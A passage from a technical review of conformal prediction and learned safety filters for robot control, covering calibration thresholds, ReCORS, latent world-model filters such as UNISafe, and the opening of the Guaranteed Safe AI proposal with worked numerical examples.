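UPSi's theorems assume that the networks have no systematic error wherever they agree. With conformal prediction, the engineer instead measures the model's prediction errors on the real system and makes the intervals wide enough to cover nearly all of them. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (February 2026) uses such intervals to bound the states a learned controller can reach, and trains the controller to avoid unsafe ones. The method needs no kernel, norm bound or prior. But the intervals are reliable only if later runs resemble the ones used to set them, and changing the controller can make the later runs differ.

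### A threshold from 99 errors

Suppose an engineer has 99 errors, each the distance between a predicted state and the real one, from data not used to fit the model. She wants a threshold that the next error will stay below with probability 95%.

The 99 held-out errors and the next error make 100. These errors are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. If the errors are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The threshold is therefore the 95th smallest held-out error, since the next error exceeds it only if its rank is between 96 and 100, which has a probability of 5%.

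With n held-out errors and an accepted miss probability α, the threshold is the error of rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this rank is greater than n, no finite threshold works. The engineer therefore needs at least (1 − α)/α errors, or 19 for α = 5%. Nothing in the argument depends on the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors and gets wide intervals, but the coverage is the same.

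The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out errors as well as over the next error, so a particular set can give lower coverage. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann and colleagues, coverage follows a beta distribution across sets if the errors are continuous. With 99 errors, about one set in 20 gives a threshold that covers less than 91% of future errors. With 19, about one set in seven gives a threshold that covers less than 90%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that her own threshold covers at least 95% of future errors can use the largest of 59 errors. That threshold covers less than 95% only if all 59 errors lie below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

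### Covering fifty steps

Prediction errors within a run are usually not exchangeable, because they tend to grow over time and a single disturbance, such as a gust of wind, can affect several steps. Calibration for a 50-step run therefore treats each complete run as one data point.

One way to cover a whole run is to split the allowed miscoverage α evenly over its steps. For 95% coverage of a 50-step run, the union bound requires 99.9% coverage at each step, which takes at least 999 calibration runs. Another way is to score each calibration run by its largest error and compute a single threshold from the scores. This takes as few as 19 runs, but the threshold has to cover the larger errors late in the run, so it is wider than necessary at the start.

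*Conformal Reachability* also uses a 2024 refinement by Cleaveland and colleagues, which multiplies the error at each step by a weight and takes the largest result as the run's score. Smaller weights for later steps let the intervals widen over the run. The weights have to be chosen on separate data, because choosing them on the calibration runs would make those runs' scores too low.

The table compares the three options for a simple case in which each step adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The widths assume plenty of calibration data.

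| Method | Minimum calibration runs | Interval at step 1 | Interval at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split α over the steps | 999 | ±0.33 | ±2.3 |
| Largest error in the run | 19 | ±1.5 | ±1.5 |
| Largest weighted error | 19, plus runs for the weights | ±0.28 | ±2.0 |

Splitting gives narrower intervals than the unweighted score for the first 21 steps and wider ones after that. With suitable weights, the score gives intervals that are narrower at every step than those from splitting.

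### No assumption about the model, and little computation

The survey argues for conformal prediction because it requires no assumptions about the learned model or the form of the data's distribution. The Gaussian process methods needed a norm bound B or a trusted kernel, and Wicker and colleagues' method needed a good posterior. Conformal prediction also needs no formula for how errors compound. An engineer who wants an interval for step 50 compares the model's 50-step predictions with real runs, so the measured error already includes the accumulated model error and noise.

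The computation is mainly sorting a list of errors, which takes well under a second even for a million runs. The survey contrasts this with exact verification of a neural network, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Wicker and colleagues' certificates took hours on 90 processor cores even for a small network.

Conformal prediction can also correct the uncertainty estimates of other models. The engineer divides each error by the standard deviation the model predicts at that input, then calibrates the ratio. If the threshold for the ratio is 3, the interval is ±0.3 where an ensemble predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 and ±0.6 where it predicts 0.2. The intervals are wider where the ensemble is more uncertain, but the guarantee still holds only on average over inputs.

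### Checking a learned controller

ReCORS, the method in *Conformal Reachability*, starts with a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its training penalises errors more heavily in state variables that matter for safety. For a cart with a hinged pole, the limits are 0.2 radians for the pole's angle and 2.4 metres for the cart's position. If each side of a limit counts as a separate constraint, the paper's formula weights squared errors in the angle 36 times as heavily as those in the angular speed, and squared errors in the position twice as heavily.

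To predict a run, the program starts from a given state and alternates between the controller and the network. It gets a conformal error bound for each step by comparing such predictions with real runs of the same controller. The reachable set at a step is the predicted state plus or minus that step's bound. If the network predicts an angle of 0.15 radians and the bound is 0.04, the set spans 0.11 to 0.19 and passes the check. With a bound of 0.06, the set extends to 0.21 and fails.

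The program can check simple limits like these one state variable at a time, but more complicated limits need a neural network verifier. A starting state passes only if the set at every step avoids the unsafe states. The program repeats the check for many random starting states and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the share of all starting states that would pass.

### Training for a longer safe horizon

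An engineer could apply this check to any finished controller, but ReCORS also uses it during training. The conformal threshold is hard to use directly, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights. ReCORS therefore trains a second network to predict the error bound for each state and action. The loss for this network penalizes wide bounds and bounds that cover too few of the recorded transitions.

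Training rewards the controller for performing well on the task, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and for ending runs further from the safety limits than it began them. It penalises the worst violation of a limit by any predicted state plus or minus its bound. The horizon starts short and grows by one step whenever the controller passes the check with enough coverage, and at regular intervals even if it does not. In each round, the program collects new runs with the current controller and uses them to update the dynamics model.

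The approximate bounds are used only to guide training. The final check uses conformal thresholds from 1,000 calibration runs and tests 2,000 further starting states. When the scores are weighted, 100 of the calibration runs set the weights and the other 900 set the threshold.

### Seven simulated tasks

| Task | Variables | Main safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4 | Pole angle and cart position |
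| Lane following | 3 | 0.7 m from the lane's centre, 45° from its direction |
| Drone in two dimensions | 6 | Fixed obstacles, 60° of tilt |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Fixed obstacles, 72° of tilt |
| HalfCheetah running robot | 17 | Speed |
| CarGoal, a car with distance sensors | 72 | Hazard zones and fragile objects |

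The team compared ReCORS with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO. The first four limit violations on average, while RESPO learns to estimate whether the system can stay safe. The paper reports most results as curves.

On the cart and pole, none of the five other algorithms had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS had a high verified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. ReCORS also had better verified safety on the remaining tasks, with some exceptions for the drones. RESPO had long verified horizons with both fixed and moving obstacles, and CRPO did with fixed ones. But their drones earned very little reward because they had learned to stay almost in place.

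In simulated runs much longer than the verified horizons, ReCORS violated the limits at few time steps. It violated them far less often than the other algorithms on the three-dimensional drone, and no more often than the best of them elsewhere. It earned more reward than all five other algorithms on the two-dimensional drone, but PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO earned more on HalfCheetah, where both had worse verified safety.

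The comparison of verified safety favors ReCORS because its controller was trained to be predictable by a learned model. A controller from another algorithm can fail the check because the model predicts its behavior poorly, even if the controller would never crash. The results from the longer runs are better evidence that ReCORS controllers are safer.

Splitting α and using weighted scores gave similar results on most tasks. The team attributes this to errors that stayed at a similar level throughout the run, which made the best weights nearly equal. With α = 10% and 1,000 calibration runs, splitting α cannot cover more than 100 steps.

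### A ceiling of 83 per cent

The theorem in *Conformal Reachability* gives the probability of a safe run as at least

(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

where p is the share of the N tested starting states that pass. With N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.03. Even if every starting state passes, the formula gives only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%.

The theorem assumes that the conformal sets have 90% coverage from every fixed starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so the theorem's formula, p(1 − α), can overstate the probability of safety. Suppose the real run always stays inside the sets from 90% of starting states, and always leaves them and crashes from the other 10% (α = 0.1). If 60% of starting states pass the check (p = 0.6), including all of that 10%, only 50% are certain to be safe, but the formula gives 54%. The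 valid calculation is p − α, which differs little from p(1 − α) when nearly all starting states pass.

The factor 1 − δ also mixes the chance of a safe run with the confidence in the data. An engineer who keeps them separate, and whose 2,000 starting states all pass, could claim at least 87% safety with 95% confidence in the tested share. The 87% should be a percentage point or two lower to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The guarantee for a fixed controller still holds after this correction.

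A bigger objection is that counting failures gives a much stronger guarantee from the same runs, without a model or reachable sets. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs violates a limit, the violation rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The conformal sets are still useful because they show which starting states pass, give the training algorithm something to improve, and let an engineer check a new limit without repeating the runs, provided the limit does not affect the controller's actions.

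### When the controller changes

Both guarantees apply to new runs of the same controller from the same distribution of starting states. Retraining the controller after calibration changes the mix of states it visits, so the new errors are no longer exchangeable with the calibration errors and coverage can fall below 90%.

ReCORS partly avoids this problem by collecting new runs in every round of training. With the correction above, the final guarantee is valid if the calibration runs come from the finished controller and are not used in training. But *Conformal Reachability* does not discuss controllers that change after calibration, which would require new calibration runs after each update.

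The problem does not arise when the controller cannot influence the errors. In one example from the survey, a robot must pass within 0.6 of two targets whose positions are reported by noisy sensors. The engineer calibrates a threshold C for the sensor errors, and the planner aims to pass within 0.6 − C of the reported positions. The sensor errors do not depend on the robot's path, so the engineer can replace the planner without recalibrating. In simulations that required 95% coverage, the threshold covered 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the errors with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, respectively.

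A learned dynamics model's errors can depend on the controller, so the engineer has to account for the shift in errors when the controller changes. Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold to cover any shift up to a stated size. If changing the controller alters the probability of any range of errors by at most three percentage points, a threshold with 98% coverage under the old controller has at least 95% under the new one. If the change could be five points or more, no finite threshold guarantees 95%. The engineer also has to know the size of the shift in advance, which is difficult without running the new controller.

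Weighted conformal prediction instead gives more weight to calibration runs that are more likely under the new controller than under the old one. A run's weight is the ratio of its probabilities under the two controllers. If the controllers choose actions at random with known probabilities, the engineer can calculate this ratio without knowing the dynamics, because the transition probabilities are the same under both controllers and cancel, leaving only the action probabilities. But the weights can become so large that a few runs determine the threshold. For example, if the new controller is 10% more likely to choose each action in a 50-step run, that run gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. ReCORS controllers are deterministic, so a retrained controller will usually choose actions that the old one never took in the same states, and the method then fails completely.

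The survey also covers adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after observing misses during operation.

### Calibrating on the stationary distribution

Even with a fixed controller, the states a robot visits can change during a run. A drone that takes off and then patrols a corridor spends its first seconds in states it never revisits. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) address this by calibrating on the system's stationary distribution, also called its invariant measure. If the current state comes from this distribution, so does every later state. Many systems eventually settle into such a distribution.

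The engineer draws independent states from the stationary distribution, observes one step from each and computes the conformal threshold q from the one-step errors. If the robot's starting state also follows this distribution, the threshold has the same coverage at every later time. For predictions several steps ahead, Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues use the growth formula from the first section, with q as the one-step error and the learned model's Lipschitz constant as L. The resulting bounds hold at every step up to the horizon H with probability at least 1 − Hα. The engineer needs only one threshold and can choose the horizon later, whereas a threshold for whole runs depends on their length.

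The method was tested on a simulated rotating system that receives a large kick in 2.2% of its steps. The learned model was linear and could not represent the kicks. The required one-step coverage was 97.5%.

| Calibration data | Average coverage | Standard deviation between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent states, stationary distribution | 97.5% | 0.2 points |
| Independent states away from the kick | 95.4% | 0.2 points |
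| Consecutive states, stationary distribution | 92.5% | 7.1 points |
| Consecutive states, start of a run | 81.5% | 13.7 points |

The test supports the theory, but it also shows that coverage can be a poor measure of safety. The kick has size 3.0, while the correctly calibrated intervals averaged ±0.125. An interval that narrow misses every kick but can still meet the coverage target, because the target allows 2.5% misses and kicks occur less often than that.

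The same effect explains much of the five-step result. The method's average radius was 0.39, compared with 3.0 for a threshold on the largest error in the run. But its guarantee was only 1 − 5 × 0.025 = 87.5%, while the threshold's target was 97.5%. A kick occurs in about 11% of five-step runs, so the method could miss those runs and still meet its guarantee. It covered 89.1% of runs. The threshold had to cover most of the runs with kicks to meet its target, and it covered 97.5% of all runs.

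The stationary distribution has to exist, and the engineer has to be able to sample from it independently. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues approximate it by running a long simulation and discarding the start. A real robot would have to operate for a long time before the guarantee applied. The stationary regime also excludes take-off, landing and emergency braking, when accidents may be more likely. Changing the controller generally changes the stationary distribution. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues acknowledge that this can invalidate the calibration, and they leave controlled systems to future work. Their method therefore handles states that change over time under fixed dynamics, but it still requires recalibration after retraining.

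### How many samples it takes to find the whole reachable set

Conformal prediction requires the same 19 runs whether a system has two state variables or twelve, because it limits only the probability that a run leaves the predicted set. It doesn't limit how far the run goes outside that set, so a run that leaves it may end just beyond the boundary or deep inside an obstacle.

In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) calculate how many samples a geometric guarantee requires. They measure the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reachable sets, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Keeping this distance below r requires finding every part of the reachable set larger than about r, however unlikely the system is to go there.

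In their setting, an algorithm draws starting states at random and records where the system is after a time T. Let n be the number of state variables, R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states, and G the limit on how much the distance between two runs can grow by time T. They prove that with fewer than

½ (GR/(2r))ⁿ ln(1/(2δ))

samples, every possible estimation method has a probability greater than δ of missing the required accuracy on some system. The proof constructs two systems whose reachable sets are more than 2r apart in Hausdorff distance, but whose sampled end states are hard to tell apart. No estimate can be within r of both, so with too few samples any method will often be wrong about one of them.

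For starting states in a ball of radius 1, distances that can double during the run, a required accuracy of 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives:

| State variables | Samples required in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 115 |
| 4 | 11,500 |
| 6 | 1.15 million |
| 12 | 1.15 trillion |

If distances can quadruple instead, the figure for twelve variables rises by a factor of 4,096. A longer run therefore makes the problem much harder when the dynamics spread states apart.

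Liu and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough to come within r of every point in the true set. This number grows at the same rate as the lower bound, apart from a logarithmic factor, but its constants are much larger. For two variables, it is about 84,000 in the example above, compared with 115 for the lower bound. The result requires that the set of starting states has no thin spikes, that the sampling reaches all of it with enough probability, and that the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant. Without such conditions, part of the reachable set could be so unlikely that no fixed number of samples would reliably find it.

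They then simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints under a fixed controller. They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, which uses the end states found so far to choose more informative starting states. At the reported rates of improvement, halving the error would require multiplying the number of samples by the following factors.

| State variables | Worst-case theory | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
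|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 64 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 256 | 65 | 23 |

The arms were easier than the worst case, and adversarial sampling helped, but the number of samples needed still rose with each joint. The lower bound does not strictly apply to adversarial sampling, because it assumes independent samples. The analysis also covers only systems with fixed dynamics or a fixed controller, not the reachable set over all possible control signals. An engineer would need that set for a guarantee that holds whatever a retrained controller does.

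## Safety filters on learned world models for camera-controlled robots

The robot arms in Liu and colleagues' simulations had at most eight state variables, and a program could read all of them. When a robot pulls a block out of a Jenga tower, what happens also depends on how the other blocks lean and rub against each other, and the robot observes them only through cameras. Nobody can write down a complete state for this task, let alone a dynamics model or a formula for when the tower is about to fall. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used neural networks to learn all three from recordings and built a safety filter, UNISafe, on top of them.

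### A state made from images

The Jenga robot has two cameras, and each pair of colour images contains about 393,000 numbers. A neural network called the encoder compresses them, together with seven measurements from the arm and gripper, into 1,536 numbers called the latent state. Training alone determines what each of these numbers represents, so an engineer cannot look up its meaning.

The encoder is trained with two other networks. The decoder reconstructs the images from the latent state, which pushes the encoder to keep what is visible in them. The dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Training penalises the difference between this prediction and the latent state that the encoder produces from the next images. The trained networks form a latent world model. Researchers call predictions several steps ahead without new images "imagination".

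Finally, a failure classifier learns from labelled recordings to output a positive number while the tower stands and a negative number after it falls.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced this kind of filter for an arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. A spill is easy to see in an image but very hard to describe in terms of positions and velocities. A classifier that detects spills doesn't help much on its own, because by the time a spill is visible, the robot can no longer prevent it. The filter also has to recognise the earlier states from which a spill is unavoidable.

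### Learning the safe set in imagination

Fisac and colleagues found such states for their quadrotor by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid. One of Nakamura and colleagues' latent states has 544 numbers, so a grid with only two points per number would need more than 10¹⁶³ points. They instead train a neural network to approximate the value function V by reinforcement learning, using

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min { l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

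where z is the latent state, l(z) is the classifier's output, a is the action and z′ is the predicted next latent state. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and ensures that the equation has a unique solution. Suppose the classifier gives 0.6 because the tower is still standing, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. With γ = 0.9999, V is about −0.2, so the tower will fall whatever the robot does.

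The training program encodes a random moment from the recordings, simulates what follows (up to 30 steps in the Jenga task), and updates both V and a backup controller. In use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to the backup controller if V is near or below zero for the predicted state. No real tower has to fall during training, although the recordings must contain some falls.

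Unlike the quadrotor's value function, this one does not account for a worst-case disturbance, and nobody has proved that the trained network is close to the true solution. Nakamura and colleagues add that even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In their tests, the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an imitation-trained controller alone.

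### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model's predictions can be badly wrong outside its training data. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car whose model was trained without any runs into one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place instead. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

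UNISafe therefore measures how familiar each prediction is. An ensemble like UPSi's, with five networks (ten for the car), learns to predict the next latent state. These networks are separate from the world model because training several complete world models together would be difficult and take a lot of compute. The uncertainty score is the entropy, or spread, of the networks' pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty. If two networks predict 11.9 and 12.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is 0.38. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the score falls to 0.03 because the same difference is small compared with the noise.

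The ensemble has to score the state and action together. When Seo and colleagues scored only how common the predicted latent state was, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe in one car test, compared with 5% when it used the ensemble score. The latent state alone gives little warning because the world model tends to map unfamiliar situations to familiar-looking latent states.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar. For a simulated block task, the team took 100 held-out runs and found, for each run, the score that 95% of its steps stayed below. The 96th smallest of these 100 values became ε. The filter then replaces the classifier's output with

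min { l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u is the uncertainty score and κ is a positive constant. If l(z) = 0.7, ε = 0.4, u = 0.5 and κ = 1, the result is −0.1, so the state counts as a failure although the classifier considers it safe. The value function learns to avoid unfamiliar predictions in the same way as fallen towers, including states from which the robot could not help entering unfamiliar territory. In an extended version, the robot stops and asks for help if even the backup action has a score above ε.

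Seo and colleagues claim a guarantee only for the threshold, not for the filter as a whole. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the held-out runs, then with probability at least 95%, no more than 5% of its steps will count as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers. For example, five identical networks would always agree, so their threshold would be zero and they would satisfy the guarantee without ever raising an alarm.

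### Blocks and a Jenga tower

In the main simulation, a Franka robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The team tested two task controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation, and added a hard setting in which block size, weight and friction varied. The table compares UNISafe with Nakamura and colleagues' filter, which does not use the uncertainty score.

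| Controller and setting | Failures, no filter | Failures, score ignored | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, no filter → UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% → 8% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% → 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% → 14% |
| Imitation, hard | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% → 31% |

The imitation controller failed more often with the filter that ignores uncertainty than with no filter, because the filter's backup actions were based on wrong predictions. UNISafe had far fewer failures, partly because the robot ran out of time more often. The success rate still rose in all four rows. Replacing the score with a simpler one that mixes noise and ignorance lowered the failure rate in the first row slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished.

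In the car simulations, the score helped most when the training data contained few examples of danger. With 1,000 cautious runs and 50 random ones, the filter without the score classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate. The team also used the car's true position to switch off the penalty for unfamiliarity outside the arena, an advantage UNISafe would not have on a real robot.

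For the hardware test, the team trained on 720 recorded runs with a real Jenga tower, 90 of them failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter that ignores uncertainty and in 8% with UNISafe. Because all the replays were of failures, the test could not measure how often UNISafe blocks safe moves. The blocks also started in the same arrangement each time, apart from small shifts.

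### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Like UPSi, UNISafe works only if disagreement rises when predictions go wrong. Berger and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, using world models of the same type. They started imagined runs from unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with a simulator. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar runs, while error kept growing. The researchers attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the latent state drifts towards familiar regions whether or not the real robot would go there. The models also overestimated rewards.

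UNISafe partly protects against this effect. Its value function keeps the worst moment of an imagined run, so a single early step above the threshold marks the whole run as unsafe. But if each step stays slightly below the threshold, UNISafe does not detect the accumulated error.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case in which the disagreement never rises. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. All the networks in the ensemble kept predicting the normal speed, so the disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

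### Learning from errors during the run

Cao and Bansal's filter instead uses an error the robot can observe. At each step, it measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder produces from the new images. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on past errors, and searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest V. If that value is too low, the backup controller takes over.

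The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the conformal threshold after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. The next threshold is the conformal quantile of all errors so far, with αₜ₊₁ as the accepted miss rate. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 for their robot arms, so αₜ falls by 0.04 after a miss and rises by 0.01 otherwise.

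Suppose a robot has recorded 19 errors (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.9) and αₜ is 0.2. The threshold is the 16th smallest error, 1.6. The robot then spends three steps crossing a slippery patch.

| Step | αₜ | Threshold | New error | Miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.5 | yes |
| 21 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 2.6 | yes |
| 22 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 2.4 | no |
| 23 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 24 | 0.14 | 2.4 | | |

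A long series of misses would push αₜ down to zero, where the threshold becomes infinite and another miss is impossible. The average miss rate therefore approaches 20% for any sequence of errors, even without exchangeability. With these settings, it differs from 20% by at most 17/T after T steps. This bound is uninformative for the first 17 steps, and it allows all the misses to occur close to an obstacle.

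An infinite ball would be useless because it would include codes that match no real scene, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value calibrated on held-out runs (2.0 in their arm simulation). With that cap, the ball at step 22 of the example would be too small to contain the real state. Their theorem for the capped radius also requires exchangeability, which a slippery floor violates. The theorem is also weak. For a ten-second run with their hardware settings, it gives a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of steps. Even when the radius is large enough, safety depends on the learned V and on a search that may miss the lowest value. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

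Which error is tracked matters as much as the update rule. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, had earlier applied the same rule to the value function, comparing the predicted safety of an action with a value recalculated after the next image. They describe the result as a soft guarantee that limits the long-run share of wrong assessments. In the slippery zone, the error between the two values stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal explain that a value function trained inside a wrong model can be self-consistent but wrong about the world.

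### A vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe classified many states as unfamiliar and kept calling the backup controller, so the arm often stalled. Huriot and colleagues had also criticized UNISafe because it can block states that are unfamiliar but safe.

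The team replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures, while the other two filters prevented few. When the images arrived ten steps late, or about two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

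Like the online test on Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor, this filter can react only after it has measured an error. It works well for a slippery floor that begins well before the obstacle, but its warning comes too late if the first large error is the tower falling.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) restores the adversarial disturbance that earlier latent filters left out. In its example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate. The same motion can succeed or flip the egg, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the cameras cannot detect. The value function is computed from the worst outcome within a set of plausible next states. This set is based on the model's predicted distribution and excludes unfamiliar states, whereas a ball can contain physically impossible ones. Conformal prediction determines the set's size.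 On a Franka arm, this method reduced the failure rate of a safety filter from 44% to 13%.

### What the latent state leaves out

All these filters depend on the information the encoder keeps. If two scenes produce the same latent state, a filter has to treat them alike, even if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. To rarely accept the action where it is dangerous, the filter must also refuse it where it is safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much conservatism this causes.

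The overlap is the share of safe steps that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe step, where a cell is a group of recorded steps with similar latent states and similar actions. Suppose one cell has 40 safe steps and no unsafe ones, a second has 50 safe and one unsafe, and a third has 10 safe and nine unsafe. The overlap is then 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe steps are in the second and third cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both of those cells to refuse all ten unsafe steps, so it must refuse at least 60% of the safe steps. This result is exact for the recorded data, but it depends on the cell size. The overlap would be 100% with a single cell and zero with one step per cell, so comparisons are meaningful only between similar cell sizes.

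Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The designs used safety labels to train either a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder beside it. They used conformal prediction on held-out unsafe actions to set each filter to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions on average. Unlike UNISafe's bound, this one covers missed dangers, but it requires labelled examples of the danger. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

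| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model itself | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first filter accepted 15% of the dangerous moves towards the block. It still met its 2% target because the target is an average over all dangers in the maze, and most of those come from walls. The block was visible in the images but missing from the latent state, so no classifier working from that state could have detected it. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter, and collisions fell from about 48% of runs to 7%. The other two filters reduced collisions further, to 4% and 1%, but they stopped the planner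 in most runs.

UNISafe resembles the second design because its failure classifier trains together with the world model, but that design's poor result may not carry over to UNISafe. The maze model was not trained to reconstruct its images, so its encoder had less training pressure to represent the block. UNISafe's world model was trained to reconstruct its images, although an encoder trained this way can still lose a small object, because the object contributes little to the reconstruction error. Mootz and colleagues tested one world model in one simulated environment. They also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% bound does not formally cover the actions that the planner chose.

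## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the Safeguarded AI programme

In the robot cases so far, an engineer could name the danger, such as a wall, a spill or a falling tower. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of guarantee for advanced AI systems that might run power grids, write software or advise patients. The position paper defines the approach and argues that it is necessary and feasible. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up a £59 million programme to try the approach in practice.

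### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change the world. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier calculates or bounds the probability that the AI meets the specification in that model. The world model can be a neural network trained on images, a set of equations, or a computer program that a language model writes and human experts check.

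In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of controller and world model, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. Jackson and colleagues' method has the same structure, with an interval Markov decision process as the world model, a temporal-logic formula as the specification and a model checker as the verifier.

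Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of the proposal by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A black-box simulator, such as the Jenga robot's latent world model, is on the lowest level that includes a world model. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels count as strong. At these levels, the verifier can at least quantify how much of the state space a finite calculation has left unchecked.

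They argue that testing alone cannot give such assurance. In one of their examples, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is generous, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average would still pass the test 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. They add that the estimate could become invalid if other drivers got used to autonomous vehicles and began driving more aggressively around them.

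### When one probability is not enough

The proposal distinguishes Bayesian uncertainty, which a probability can express, from Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can justify a single probability. Suppose an AI plans a town's electricity supply. Weather records show that 20% of days are hot, and the main line can overload only on hot days. The risk of overload on a hot day is 1% if residents respond to a request to use less power and 20% if they ignore it. Nobody has made such a request before, so there are no data on how residents will react.

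The overall risk per day is then between 0.2% and 4%. Suppose the limit is 3%. A planner who gives each reaction a probability of one half gets 2.1% and approves the plan. A verifier that has to allow for either reaction gets 4% and rejects it. Mathematicians call the set of distributions used in such a calculation a credal set.

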